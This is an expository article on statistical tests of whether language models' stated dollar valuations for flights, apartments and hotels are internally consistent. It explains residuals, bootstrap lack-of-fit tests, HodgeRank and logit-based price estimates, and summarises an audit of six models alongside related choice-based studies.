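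The interval for the residual excludes zero, so the researcher rejects the hypothesis that the two formats agree on average. The evidence that the formats favour different flights is weaker. The item answers favour x, with an interval entirely below zero. The direct answer favours y, but its interval includes zero, so the model's long-run average direct answer might also favour x.

Ford and colleagues count a supported reversal only when both intervals exclude zero, on opposite sides. This pair doesn't qualify, and would need 35 direct answers instead of 15 to do so if the direct average stayed at $10. Every supported reversal also has a residual whose interval excludes zero, but many pairs with such a residual show no reversal.

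In the path test, a path with one intermediate offer also involves three averages, so its standard error is again $13.4. Longer paths are noisier, and with 16 steps the standard error would be about $32.

The factor of 1.96 is slightly too small for samples of this size, because the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation from the same few answers. For three sets of 15 roughly normal answers, the "95%" interval would contain the true residual about 94% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found a larger shortfall in simulated pass-or-fail tests, where intervals of this kind based on 100 results contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time. That figure doesn't apply directly to dollar amounts, but answers bunched at a few round numbers could cause a similar shortfall.

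A worse problem arises when all the answers are identical. Their standard deviation is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point and even a $1 residual counts as a definite inconsistency. But 15 answers of $300 don't prove that the model always answers $300. A model that answered $350 on 18% of calls and $300 on the rest would average $309, and it would still have about a 5% chance of giving 15 answers of $300 in a row. A gap of a few dollars based on identical answers is therefore weak evidence of inconsistency, even though the interval has no width.

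### Fitting one value to each flight

Local tests examine one comparison at a time. Ford and colleagues test whether one utility function could account for all the answers by giving each item a single value and choosing the values that best reproduce the averages.

For the two flights, call the values u and w. The item answers suggest that u is 300 and w is 400. The direct answer of +$10 has to be adjusted for prices before it says anything about the items alone. Flight y costs $140 more than x and is still better by $10, so the direct answer implies that y is worth $150 more. No pair of values satisfies all three, and least squares chooses the pair with the smallest sum of squared errors:

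(u − 300)² + (w − 400)² + (w − u − 150)²

The minimum is at about $283 for x and $417 for y. Their difference is $133, so each of the three answers differs from its fitted value by $16.7. The lack of fit, which is the square root of the average squared error, is therefore also $16.7. This is one third of the $50 residual because the fit spreads the contradiction evenly over the three answers.

The lack of fit thus depends on which questions are on the list. Suppose the researcher adds ten more flights, with one item query for each and no comparisons. Each new flight has its own value, which can match its one answer exactly. The average now includes ten perfect fits, so the lack of fit falls from $16.7 to about $8, although x and y are as inconsistent as before.

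Adding direct questions also changes the fitted values. If the researcher compares x and y at ten different pairs of prices and every answer implies a $150 difference, the fitted values move to about $276 and $424, which differ by nearly that amount. The lack of fit is then about $10. With many more item queries than direct questions, the fitted values would instead move toward the answers to those queries. The fitted values are a compromise weighted by the number of questions in each format, so they shouldn't be mistaken for the traveller's true valuations.

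A researcher can use the lack of fit to compare models that answered the same list of questions, but should be careful when comparing it across different lists. Each of Ford and colleagues' flight fits has 38 questions and 19 free values, while each hotel fit has 23 questions and three free values. The flight fits can therefore adjust far more to inconsistent answers.

Ford and colleagues give every question equal weight, so the lack of fit is the typical error for a question picked at random. Giving more weight to questions with steadier answers would estimate the values more precisely if the model were consistent, but it would also give great influence to any question that the model always answers with the same number.

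### Simulating a consistent model

Even a perfectly consistent model would show some lack of fit, because each average contains random error. If every question has the same standard deviation, the expected square of the lack of fit for a consistent model is

[(number of questions − number of free values) / number of questions] × (standard deviation)² / repeats

For the two flights this is (1/3) × 900/15, or 20, so a lack of fit of about $4.5 would be unremarkable, but the observed value is $16.7. With many questions whose answers vary by different amounts, the researcher also needs to know how often chance would produce a value as large as the observed one. Ford and colleagues estimate this with a simulation method called the bootstrap.

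They start by subtracting each question's average from its own answers. For flight x, answers of $270, $300 and $330 would become −$30, $0 and +$30. These centred answers keep the spread and shape of the originals but contain no information about the flight's value.

They then construct the answers of an imaginary consistent model. The fitted values imply an average answer of $283 for x, $417 for y and, after subtracting the $140 price difference, −$7 for the direct question. For each question, they draw 15 centred answers at random from that question's set, with repetition allowed, and add the implied average to each. The resulting answers have realistic noise around averages that fit one utility function exactly.

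Next they fit new values to the simulated answers and calculate the lack of fit again. Refitting matters because the original values were also fitted to the real answers. Without refitting, the typical simulated lack of fit in this example would be about $7.7 instead of $4.5, and the test would miss some real inconsistencies.

Ford and colleagues repeat the simulation 2,000 times. The p-value is the share of simulated values at least as large as the real one. They add one to both the count of such values and the number of simulations so that the p-value is never zero. For the two flights, a consistent model would produce a lack of fit of $16.7 or more only about twice in 10,000 runs, so 2,000 simulations would probably contain one such case or none.

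The bootstrap doesn't assume that the answers follow a bell curve, but it can't reproduce variation missing from the sample. With 15 answers, the centred set understates the standard deviation by about 3% on average, so the test rejects slightly too easily. If all the answers to a question are identical, the simulated answers will be too. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were also too narrow in small samples.

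### Testing several groups

Ford and colleagues run the global test separately for each kind of item and each description of a user, which gives nine groups per model. A consistent model would have a 37% chance of failing at least one of nine independent tests at the 5% level. They therefore divide 5% by nine and reject a group only if its p-value is 0.0056 or less. This Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false rejection among the nine to at most 5%, whether or not the groups are independent.

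The stricter threshold requires at least 179 simulations. With 100, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099, which is above the threshold, so no group could fail the test. With 2,000, a group fails if ten or fewer simulated values reach the observed one.

The local intervals are uncorrected, so a few can exclude zero by chance. One such interval among 48 cross-format comparisons is weak evidence of a mismatch, but 30 would be hard to attribute to chance. The correction also covers only one model at a time, so someone who tested six models and reported the worst would need an even stricter threshold.

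### Rejection and size

A p-value doesn't measure how large an inconsistency is. With 1,500 answers per question instead of 15, the standard error of the residual for the two flights would fall to $1.34. A $3 residual would then be statistically significant, though an error that small would rarely change a booking. With only 15 answers per question and a standard deviation of $150, the standard error would be $67, and even a $100 residual would not be significant.

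In Ford and colleagues' results, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a lack of fit of only $4.40 on one group of flight questions but still failed the test decisively. Qwen 3.6 27B had a lack of fit of $67.30 on one group of apartment questions and passed, with a p-value of 0.379. That pass is no reason to trust Qwen's valuations, because its answers varied so much that 15 per question were too few to distinguish an inconsistency from noise.

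A report should therefore give each gap in dollars and relative to price, along with its uncertainty. For the two flights, the residual is 17% of their mean price, and the lower end of its interval, $24, is 8%. The 8% is the more cautious figure to use when deciding whether the inconsistency matters.

Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the answers, as psychologists often do with experimental effects, would be misleading here. The $50 residual is 1.7 standard deviations when the standard deviation is $30, but it would be 17 if the standard deviation were $3, even though the discrepancy would still be $50 for a program that relies on the answers. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) warns that the low variance of models' answers can inflate effect sizes in this way.

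### Separating the consistent part from the cycles

The global fit is closely related to HodgeRank, Jiang and colleagues' method for ranking items from incomplete ratings or comparisons. HodgeRank also uses least squares to find the scores whose differences best match the measured comparisons. It splits the measurements into a part that one set of scores can reproduce and a remainder made up of cycles.

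In the earlier example of three flights, B beat A by $20, C beat B by $30 and C beat A by $90. Least squares divides the $40 path residual equally among the three comparisons, so the consistent part has B ahead of A by $33.3, C ahead of B by $43.3 and C ahead of A by $76.7. This leaves a remainder of $13.3 on each comparison, circulating around the triangle.

The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the original measurements. Here the consistent part accounts for 8,867 of 9,400, or 94%, and the cycle for the remaining 6%. Jiang and colleagues call the size of this remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They point out that a large remainder need not be noise, since someone who judges by several criteria at once can have genuinely cyclic preferences.

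HodgeRank can split the remainder again, into inconsistencies within triangles and inconsistencies that appear only in longer loops. If nearly all of the remainder lies within triangles, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the ranking is still informative about items far apart but unreliable for items close together. A booking program could then trust the model to separate good flights from bad ones, but not to choose between the best two. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) does not need the second category because it assumes an underlying preference for every pair, including pairs that nobody compared, so every longer loop divides into triangles.

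If "buying nothing" counts as another alternative, item queries are comparisons too, and the cross-format test is a loop test. The answer of $300 for flight x is then a comparison between x and nothing. Going from nothing to x adds $300, going from x to y adds $150, and going back from y to nothing subtracts $400. The loop should sum to zero but sums to $50, and a third of that is the $16.7 error on each answer in the least-squares fit.

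HodgeRank usually gives more weight to pairs with more comparisons, whereas Ford and colleagues weight all questions equally. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which uses HodgeRank to rank language models, suggests weighting by the number of comparisons. HodgeRank's remainder is also only a set of amounts, and *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts* (2025) notes that someone has to choose a threshold before calling any of them a conflict. Ford and colleagues' bootstrap provides a threshold for how much disagreement chance could produce, but how many dollars of disagreement are acceptable depends on what the program will do with the answers.

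## What an audit of six models found

Ford and colleagues ran these tests on Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B from OpenAI, Llama 3.3 70B from Meta and Qwen 3.6 27B from Alibaba. They call this an audit because it compares each model's answers with its other answers rather than with a person's. Every model gave some answers that no single utility function could reproduce. The clearest disagreements were between item queries and offer-pair queries.

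### Flights, apartments and hotels

The questions cover three domains, with three descriptions of a user in each. One traveller puts a low fare first, one puts a short trip first and one tries to balance the two. The apartment descriptions set similar priorities among rent, space and commuting time. Among the hotel guests, one wants good value, one wants a low nightly price, and one cares about both price and rating and would pay more for a clearly better hotel, "but not without limit". None of the nine descriptions gives a dollar amount.

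Flights differ in travel time and airline, and apartments in floor area, commute, bedrooms and type of building. Three offers in each domain serve as starting points for the comparisons. The apartments are a 380-square-foot studio at $1,400 a month, a one-bedroom flat at $2,200 and a two-bedroom flat in a high-rise at $3,400. The flights are a five-hour Delta flight at $220, a six-and-a-half-hour United flight at $360 and an eight-hour American flight at $520. The cheapest flight is also the quickest, so only the airline could give a traveller a reason to choose one of the other two.

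The hotel set is much smaller, with nine offers. Three rooms that differ only in their star rating (0.5, 2.8 or 5) each appear at $100, $550 and $1,000 a night, so the set includes a half-star room at $1,000 and a five-star room at $100.

For each description, Ford and colleagues chose six pairs of flights, six pairs of apartments or four pairs of hotel offers. Each pair needed five offer-pair queries. One compared the two offers directly, and the other four covered two alternative paths between them, each through one intermediate offer. The nine descriptions gave 48 pairs and 240 offer-pair queries. Another 60 item queries covered the items in those pairs, for a total of 300 questions. Each model answered every question 15 times, and its answers provided 48 cross-format comparisons and 96 path comparisons.

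### Fitting one utility function

For five of the models, the bootstrap test rejects a shared utility function in all nine groups of answers, one for each description. For Qwen, it does so in four of the nine. In 44 of the other five models' 45 groups, the p-value is below 0.001, so at most one of the 2,000 simulated sets of consistent answers fitted as badly as the real answers did.

The table gives the lack of fit, averaged over the three descriptions in each domain. The percentages are relative to the mean listed price of the offers compared, which is about $370 for flights, $2,300 a month for apartments and $550 a night for hotels.

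| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Groups rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% ($16.9) | 1.6% ($38.3) | 19.9% ($109.2) | 9 of 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% ($7.7) | 2.0% ($47.5) | 18.9% ($104.0) | 9 of 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% ($14.6) | 2.2% ($51.7) | 19.2% ($105.7) | 9 of 9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% ($10.9) | 3.2% ($73.9) | 23.2% ($127.6) | 9 of 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% ($18.1) | 6.1% ($142.3) | 36.0% ($198.0) | 9 of 9 |
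| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% ($18.4) | 2.8% ($65.3) | 44.9% ($247.2) | 4 of 9 |

Gemini had the smallest lack of fit for flights and hotels, and Claude had the smallest for apartments. Llama's lack of fit for apartments was 6.1%, or $142 a month, which adds up to about $1,700 over a one-year lease.

The flight figures look small given how decisively the answers fail the test. One reason is that the fit can hide much of the inconsistency. Of the 19 flights in a group, 11 appear only as intermediate stops on a path and have no item query, so their fitted values can be whatever best matches the path answers. A single cross-format residual can also be several times the lack of fit, as in the earlier two-flight example.

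Dividing by the full price also makes the errors look smaller than they may be for a booking program, which has to estimate what the difference between two flights is worth. That is usually much less than the fare. If a traveller is deciding whether to pay $80 to save three hours, a $17 error is less than 5% of an average fare but about a fifth of the $80.

The lack of fit also varied with the description. For Claude, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS, the description that puts price first gave the smallest lack of fit in 11 of 12 cases (four models in three domains). Claude's was $10.70 for the traveller who wants a low fare and $26.50 for the one who wants a short trip. GPT-OSS's rose from $40.30 to $111.50 when the tenant put space ahead of rent. For Llama and Qwen, the pattern held in only one of six cases. Three descriptions per domain are too few to establish the pattern, but a developer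 who tested the first four models only with descriptions that put price first might underestimate their lack of fit.

### Direct comparisons against separate valuations

The local tests show which kinds of answers disagree. In this table, a mismatch is a residual whose 95% interval excludes zero:

| Model | Cross-format mismatches (of 48) | Cross-format supported reversals (of 48) | Path mismatches (of 96) | Path supported reversals (of 96) |
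|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 (85.4%) | 6 (12.5%) | 66 (68.8%) | 4 (4.2%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37 (77.1%) | 4 (8.3%) | 51 (53.1%) | 1 (1.0%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 (83.3%) | 1 (2.1%) | 37 (38.5%) | 0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31 (64.6%) | 2 (4.2%) | 38 (39.6%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 (87.5%) | 5 (10.4%) | 53 (55.2%) | 2 (2.1%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 20 (41.7%) | 1 (2.1%) | 6 (6.2%) | 0 |

A consistent model would produce two or three cross-format mismatches by chance. Even Qwen had 20, and GPT-5.5 had a mismatch in each of its 18 flight comparisons.

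Most of the very large mismatches were in the hotel set. Across all six models, Ford and colleagues found 46 comparisons in which even the lower end of the interval was at least 25% of the two offers' mean price. Of these, 37 were among the 72 hotel comparisons, and only nine were among the 216 flight and apartment comparisons. Someone who read only the pooled results might think that errors this large were common in every set.

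Path mismatches were less common than cross-format mismatches in every model, and usually smaller relative to price. In these tests, a model's offer-pair answers therefore agreed with one another better than with its item answers. The number of terms doesn't explain this difference, because both residuals combine three averages, but item answers and offer-pair answers may vary by different amounts. Offer-pair answers still couldn't be added together reliably, since more than half of the path comparisons failed for Claude, Gemini and Llama.

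### Why reversals are so much rarer

The six models had 211 cross-format mismatches but only 19 supported reversals. In the other cases, either both formats favoured the same offer or the evidence was too weak to show that they favoured different ones. The mismatches are therefore much less likely to affect a program that only chooses between two offers than one that uses the amounts, for example to decide how much more a traveller should pay for a better seat.

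Twelve of the 19 reversals were in flights, six in apartments and one in hotels, even though the hotel mismatches were the largest. Hotels probably had so few reversals because their prices move in steps of $450, which can leave one offer too far ahead for an error to change the choice. On a booking site the last few candidates are often nearly tied, so reversals could be more frequent there than in any of the three domains.

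The reversal rates are also uncertain because the comparisons overlap. The 48 comparisons are 16 pairs of offers, each under three descriptions, and the same item answers recur in several of them. Claude's five flight reversals could come from as few as two pairs of flights. GPT-5.5 and Qwen had one reversal each, which is weak evidence because chance can produce one or two in 48 if one format's answers are much noisier than the other's. Noise can also hide reversals. The rates of 2.1% to 12.5% therefore describe the clear cases in this set of pairs and do not estimate how often a real booking would change.

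### Qwen's few rejections

Qwen had the fewest rejections in the global, cross-format and path tests. Its six path mismatches are about what chance would produce in 96 comparisons. Ranking the models by number of rejections would put Qwen first, but its lack of fit was the largest of the six for both flights and hotels.

Qwen passed so often because its answers were noisy. Its lack of fit in the rent-focused apartment group was $67.30, and a consistent model did at least as badly in 38% of the simulations, so noise alone would leave a lack of fit close to that. If the answers to all 39 questions in the group varied equally, their standard deviation would have to be about $380 to produce a lack of fit this large.

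With noise of that size, a cross-format residual from 15 answers per question has an interval of about ±$340. The test would miss an inconsistency of $300 a month more than half the time. Narrowing the interval to ±$100 would take about 170 answers per question. The noise is also a problem for a program that asks each question only once, because the answer could easily be several hundred dollars from the model's average.

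Qwen's passes in the other groups are no more reassuring. It failed for all three hotel descriptions and for the traveller who balances price and time, where the lack of fit was $19.10. It passed for the traveller who puts a low fare first, even though the lack of fit was larger ($21.10), because the p-value of 0.010 was above the corrected threshold of 0.0056. Without the correction for testing nine groups, Qwen would have failed in six.

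Claude shows the opposite combination, with the most path mismatches, at 68.8%, but the smallest lack of fit for apartments.

### Reading the hotel results

Each model's lack of fit, as a share of price, was four to nine times as large for hotels as for flights. The sets of questions differ too much for this to show that models judge hotels less well than flights, and Ford and colleagues call the difference between domains descriptive for that reason.

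The hotel test constrains each item value more than the apartment test does. A hotel group has 23 questions but only three free values, so a consistent model must meet 20 separate conditions. The path and cross-format comparisons account for 12 of these. The other eight require the implied values of the same three rooms to stay the same when the rooms appear at different prices. An apartment group has 18 conditions, and its path and cross-format comparisons account for all of them.

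The hotel fit has fewer free values than the flight fit, but this probably explains only a little of the gap. If the errors fell at random across the questions, fitting would reduce their typical size to about 93% of the original in a hotel group and 71% in a flight group. The remaining hotel errors would then be 1.3 times as large as the flight errors, far less than the observed four to nine times.

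The range of prices is a more likely reason. Hotel prices run from $100 to $1,000, so an answer may have to be several hundred dollars in either direction, and a small percentage error in such an answer is a large error in dollars. The model may also treat a $1,000 price as a sign that a half-star room has some merit the rating leaves out. To test whether hotels are really harder, a researcher would have to give all three domains the same number of items, the same pattern of comparisons and a similar relative spread of prices.

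### Splitting one comparison into many steps

In a separate check, Ford and colleagues tested the effect of adding more steps to a path. They divided each of four changes, two in an apartment's floor area and two in a flight's travel time, into 2, 4, 8 and 16 smaller changes. Each of the four original changes required 31 questions, and the check took a total of 1,860 calls per model.

The table gives the average size of the path residual, ignoring its sign, as a percentage of the mean price of the two offers at the ends:

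| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.7% | 10.3% | 16.5% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.6% | 9.2% | 12.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8% | 8.6% | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 8.3% | 18.3% | 25.2% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.5% | 5.4% | 12.1% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.6% | 8.8% | 17.1% | 16.2% |

For every model, the residual was larger with 8 or 16 steps than with two. Some of this increase would occur even in a perfectly consistent model, because random errors can't cancel across the four paths once their signs are dropped, and longer paths contain more errors. If all answers varied equally, noise alone would make the average residual 2.4 times as large with 16 steps as with two. The observed residual grew by a factor of 2.0 to 4.5 for five of the models and about 20 for Llama, whose two-step residual was close to zero.

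Noise is unlikely to explain GPT-OSS's residual of 36.2%, because the model's answers about each small step would have to vary by more than 40% of the price to produce it. For GPT-5.5, noise could account for more of the increase. The published intervals don't show how much noise contributed, because they come from resampling the four paths rather than the individual answers.

Those intervals are also very wide. At 16 steps, Llama's runs from 0.1% to 20.9% and Claude's from 3.2% to 32.8%. The check covers four paths, each under a single description, so it can't establish how the error grows with length in general, and Ford and colleagues do not claim that it does. Still, it gives developers good reason to test a long chain of small comparisons before relying on the total.

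### What the study leaves out

Nobody has yet asked people these 300 questions. Shoppers would probably fail some of the same tests, since the way a question presents a choice affects what people offer to pay. Ford and colleagues therefore suggest giving people and models the same questions and comparing their inconsistencies. Until someone does this, we can't tell whether a model with a 4% lack of fit is more or less consistent than the traveller it is standing in for.

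The descriptions are short and hand-written, and the offers are artificial, so the percentages don't represent any real market or population of users. The study doesn't compare amounts with binary choices. It also doesn't report the two orders of an offer pair separately, so a preference for whichever offer comes first or second could contribute to a residual.

Each format had only one wording. In his hotel tests, Kireyev tried several prompt variants with six models and found that the variants could greatly change the dollar amounts. Adding a brief description of a client raised the value that Gemma2 9B put on hotel quality from $70 to $215, and having Phi-4 Mini write out its reasoning before answering lowered its value from $1,020 to $147. The variants did not change which way the models leaned. If offer-pair and item queries respond to wording in the same way, the size of a residual could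 depend heavily on the prompt even where the preferred offer does not.

The models are hard to rank because their reasoning settings differed. Ford and colleagues switched reasoning off for Qwen and left the other five at their providers' defaults. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives medium effort as that model's default. GPT-5.5 could use hidden reasoning. Ford and colleagues list Claude's setting as "adaptive" but note that the requests contained no reasoning control, and according to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.8 runs without reasoning unless a request turns it on. Claude therefore probably answered without reasoning, as Qwen did, while Gemini reasoned first. Gemini's smaller error on flights could come from the model, the reasoning or both.

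### Later work

The study appears to have had no revision, replication or published reply by early October 2026. The closest independent evidence is Alexander and Kling's river survey, which also found a conflict between formats but compared maximum payments with yes-or-no votes on a public policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini both showed this conflict. GPT-4o mini typically put the highest acceptable tax between $400 and $1,200 a year, yet 87% of its votes supported the policy at $3,000, for a household with a lower income. Only the four older models in that survey had to name a maximum, so the survey doesn't show whether the two newest would have given amounts that matched their votes.

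Repeating the audit on newer models would change the test conditions as well as the models. The same request runs without reasoning on Claude Opus 4.8 but with it on Claude Opus 5, unless the researcher switches it off. Reasoning can't be switched off on Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. If the newer model were more consistent, a researcher would need to run Claude Opus 4.8 with reasoning on to judge how much of the improvement came from reasoning.

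## Tests that use choices or scores instead of dollar amounts

Ford and colleagues asked for every amount in dollars. Most other researchers who study what language models value ask easier questions, such as which of two options to take or how good an answer is out of ten. Neither kind of response gives an amount that can be used directly in the cross-format test. Researchers can calculate amounts from a large set of choices, but this requires assumptions that the dollar questions don't need, and calculating them from scores requires even more assumptions.

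### Getting a price from choices

Suppose the traveller can fly for eight hours at $300 or for five hours at a higher fare. A researcher changes only the price of the five-hour flight and asks the model 15 times at each price which flight the traveller would take. The model picks the five-hour flight 11 times when it costs $80 more and 4 times when it costs $140 more. At some price in between, the model would pick each flight half the time, and the extra cost at that price is the value its choices imply for the shorter trip.

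Economists usually find this point with a logit model, which is a formula for how the chance of a choice depends on price and other features. It works with log-odds, here the logarithm of the number of picks for the five-hour flight divided by the number for the eight-hour one. The log-odds are about +1 at the lower price (11 against 4) and about −1 at the higher price (4 against 11). The formula assumes that each extra dollar lowers them by the same amount:

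log-odds = a − b × (extra price)

The log-odds fall by 2 over $60, so b is about 0.033 and a is about 3.67. The choices split evenly when the log-odds are zero, which happens at an extra price of a/b, or $110. In a larger study, a is the coefficient on some attribute, −b is the coefficient on price, and a/b is the attribute's value in money.

The coefficients depend on both what a model favours and how reliably it favours it. Dividing by the price coefficient also removes the effect of reliability. If the model had picked the five-hour flight on 88% of calls at the lower price and 12% at the higher one, its choices would be more decisive and both coefficients would be about twice as large, but the even split would still come at $110.

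Once choices yield a dollar amount, the cross-format test can include it. The invented item answers for these two flights were $460 and $350, and the $110 difference matches the estimate from the choices. If the choices had instead split evenly at an extra $150, the residual against the item answers would be $40. The estimate from 30 choices has a standard error of about $12, while the mean of 15 offer-pair answers with a standard deviation of $30 would have a standard error of just under $8.

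Repeating a question this way works only if the answers vary. A model at temperature zero might take the five-hour flight every time at $80 extra and never at $140 extra. The value then lies somewhere between the two amounts, and repeating either question gives no more information. Researchers who work at temperature zero therefore use many different pairs of options, and the noise in their logit model is the variation in choices that the listed features don't explain.

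### The added assumptions

Reusens and colleagues show the full calculation on their hotel rooms. For Llama 3.3 70B the coefficient on a harbour view was 0.53 and the coefficient on price was −1.17. They had rescaled each feature by its standard deviation, which is about HK$566 for price and half the step from a city view to a harbour view. Undoing the rescaling gives (0.53/0.5) ÷ (1.17/566), or about HK$512, against the HK$511 they report. (The ratio needs a minus sign because the price coefficient is negative. Their printed formula leaves it out, but their results clearly include it.)

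The formula is additive, so a harbour view adds the same value on the 10th floor as on the 26th. A researcher can add terms for interactions between features, such as view and floor, but each term requires more data.

The dollar values also depend on how price enters the formula. Kireyev estimates the value of one extra point in a hotel's guest reviews, on a ten-point scale, with a formula that uses the logarithm of price, so the point is worth a fixed percentage of the room rate. For GPT-5.4, it is worth $107 when a room costs $250 and $214 when a room costs $500. Under the quasi-linear rule, it would be worth the same at both prices. When Kireyev used a linear price term instead, the order of the models hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.974), but the highest value was about 31 times the lowest instead of 16. The choices therefore support a ranking of the models much better than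 they support any particular dollar amount.

Dividing by the price coefficient doesn't always give a meaningful value. In one of Reusens and colleagues' prompts, the user is on a business trip and the company pays for everything. Price then had almost no effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices, and dividing by a coefficient near zero produced a value of HK$92,562 for access to the hotel's club, though no room in the experiment cost more than HK$3,200. When they added three past bookings in which the user had taken the more expensive room, the price coefficient turned positive, meaning that a higher price made the model more likely to choose a room, so they could not calculate a meaningful value. The last derivation assumed that some finite change in price makes two offers equally good. The logit calculation needs the same assumption, which may not hold when the company is paying.

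The student on a tight budget causes the opposite problem. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B took the cheaper room in more than 95% of pairs, which left few choices for estimating the value of anything else. The fitted value of a harbour view was about minus HK$20 for both models, but with so few informative choices, this does not show that either model thinks students dislike harbour views.

### Hotel rooms in Hong Kong and New York

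Reusens and colleagues took their room features from a 2015 survey of guests at a Hong Kong hotel, so the models' valuations can be compared with the guests'. Seven features, including price, make 480 possible rooms, and each room appears in exactly one of the 240 pairs. With no information about the user, all three models valued club access at much more than the guests' HK$437, with HK$849 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, HK$1,349 for GPT-4o and HK$1,874 for Llama 3.3 70B. All three valued the view less than the guests did. The logit formula fit Gemini's choices best, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.92, and Llama's worst, with 0.63.

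The main results cover only these three models. Reusens and colleagues also tried Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a Claude Haiku model, but left them out because their choices followed the order of the options, fitted the formula poorly, or implied a preference for higher prices. Any conclusion that choices yield sensible prices therefore applies only to models that passed this screen.

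Kireyev's *PriceBench* covers more models and uses real listings. He collected 179 New York hotels with rates from $45 to $1,650 a night and formed 450 pairs. Each pair appears four times, with prices, room types and review scores redrawn each time from near the hotels' real ones. This shows how a model's choice between the same two hotels responds when only those details change. The estimates for twenty models were precise enough to rank. The estimated value of one review point was $68 for Gemma2 9B and $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini, with a median of $269. Published estimates for people, which Kireyev converted to the same scale, range from $0 to about $61. Neither size nor provider predicted a model's estimate well. The figure was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano.

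Kireyev also tested whether the preferences held with more hotels to choose from. With three hotels instead of two, the models ranked in nearly the same order by price coefficient (a rank correlation of about 0.9). For five models, he used values fitted to choices between pairs to predict choices among five hotels. The predictions were right 42% to 52% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Some of the misses may be noise, but ranking five hotels by values learned from pairs would still often put a different hotel first from the one the model chooses when it sees all five.

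Neither study asked a model to state an amount. They show how stable a model's choices are from one set of choices to another, but they can't show whether GPT-4o would give an amount near HK$116 if asked directly what a harbour view is worth.

### Portfolios and the price of risk

The same method works without money if something else can serve as the common unit. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and their standard deviation, which measures risk. The prompts didn't describe an investor because the study was about the models' own default preferences. Expected return is the common unit here, and the ratio of the coefficients on risk and return shows how much return a model gives up to avoid risk.

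Their formula for a portfolio's value is V = μ − βR, where μ is the expected return in percent, R is the square of the standard deviation plus the square of the return, and β is the model's aversion to risk. Estimates of β ran from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. For example, R is 464 for a portfolio that returns 8% with a standard deviation of 20%, and 1,369 for one that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. The riskier portfolio has the higher value when β is below 4/905, or about 0.0044, so Qwen would choose it and Ministral would choose the safer one.

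For the seven open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster calculated the odds of each choice from the model's logits, the scores it computes for every possible next token before picking one. At temperature 1, the logit for "A" minus the logit for "B" is exactly the log-odds of choosing A over B. A single call gives both logits, so there is no sampling noise to average away. The other five models are available only through their providers, so Buchanan and Foster sampled their answers repeatedly.

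They also tested their method on two models whose preferences they knew, which few studies of preferences can do. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to choose as if β were 0.0001 and 0.0045, then estimated β from pairs of portfolios that were not in the training set. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The method can therefore recover a preference of the assumed form when a model has one, though an ordinary model might not have one.

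Buchanan and Foster tested language models against six conditions from the theory of choice. The models nearly always passed the conditions about ranking. Every model favoured a portfolio with more return and less risk, and circular preferences were rare. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.857 out of 1 for avoiding them, and the other models scored at least 0.957. The models did much worse on two conditions about the strength of a preference.

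One test pairs a portfolio with itself under the labels A and B, so a model should pick each label half the time. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1, and at that level the favoured label gets more than 95% of the choices on average. Buchanan and Foster call this preference harmless when the options are identical, since either label leads to the same portfolio, but it can decide the choice between options that are nearly tied. Buchanan and Foster removed it from the other estimates by asking each question in both orders and taking half the difference.

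The other condition adds a third portfolio that is worse than both of the first two. This should not change the odds between the original two, and the logit formula assumes that it doesn't. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of three, and a score of 0.122 means they changed by a factor of about 15. The effect on the inferred price of risk is less clear, because the score does not distinguish between two cases. If the third option only makes a model less decisive, both coefficients shrink and their ratio stays the same. If it shifts the model's choices towards one of the original two portfolios, the ratio can change.

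### What wording, layout and position changed

Swapping the order of the two rooms greatly changed some of the values Reusens and colleagues estimated. The value of the view fell from HK$511 to HK$193 for Llama 3.3 70B and rose from HK$116 to HK$365 for GPT-4o, but changed little for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from HK$264 to HK$241. A general bias toward the first option can't explain this, because the formula has a separate term for it. Part of the change is probably sampling error, since GPT-4o's coefficient on the view wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero in the first order. Whatever the cause, an estimate from 240 pairs shown in only one order can be wrong by a factor of two or three.

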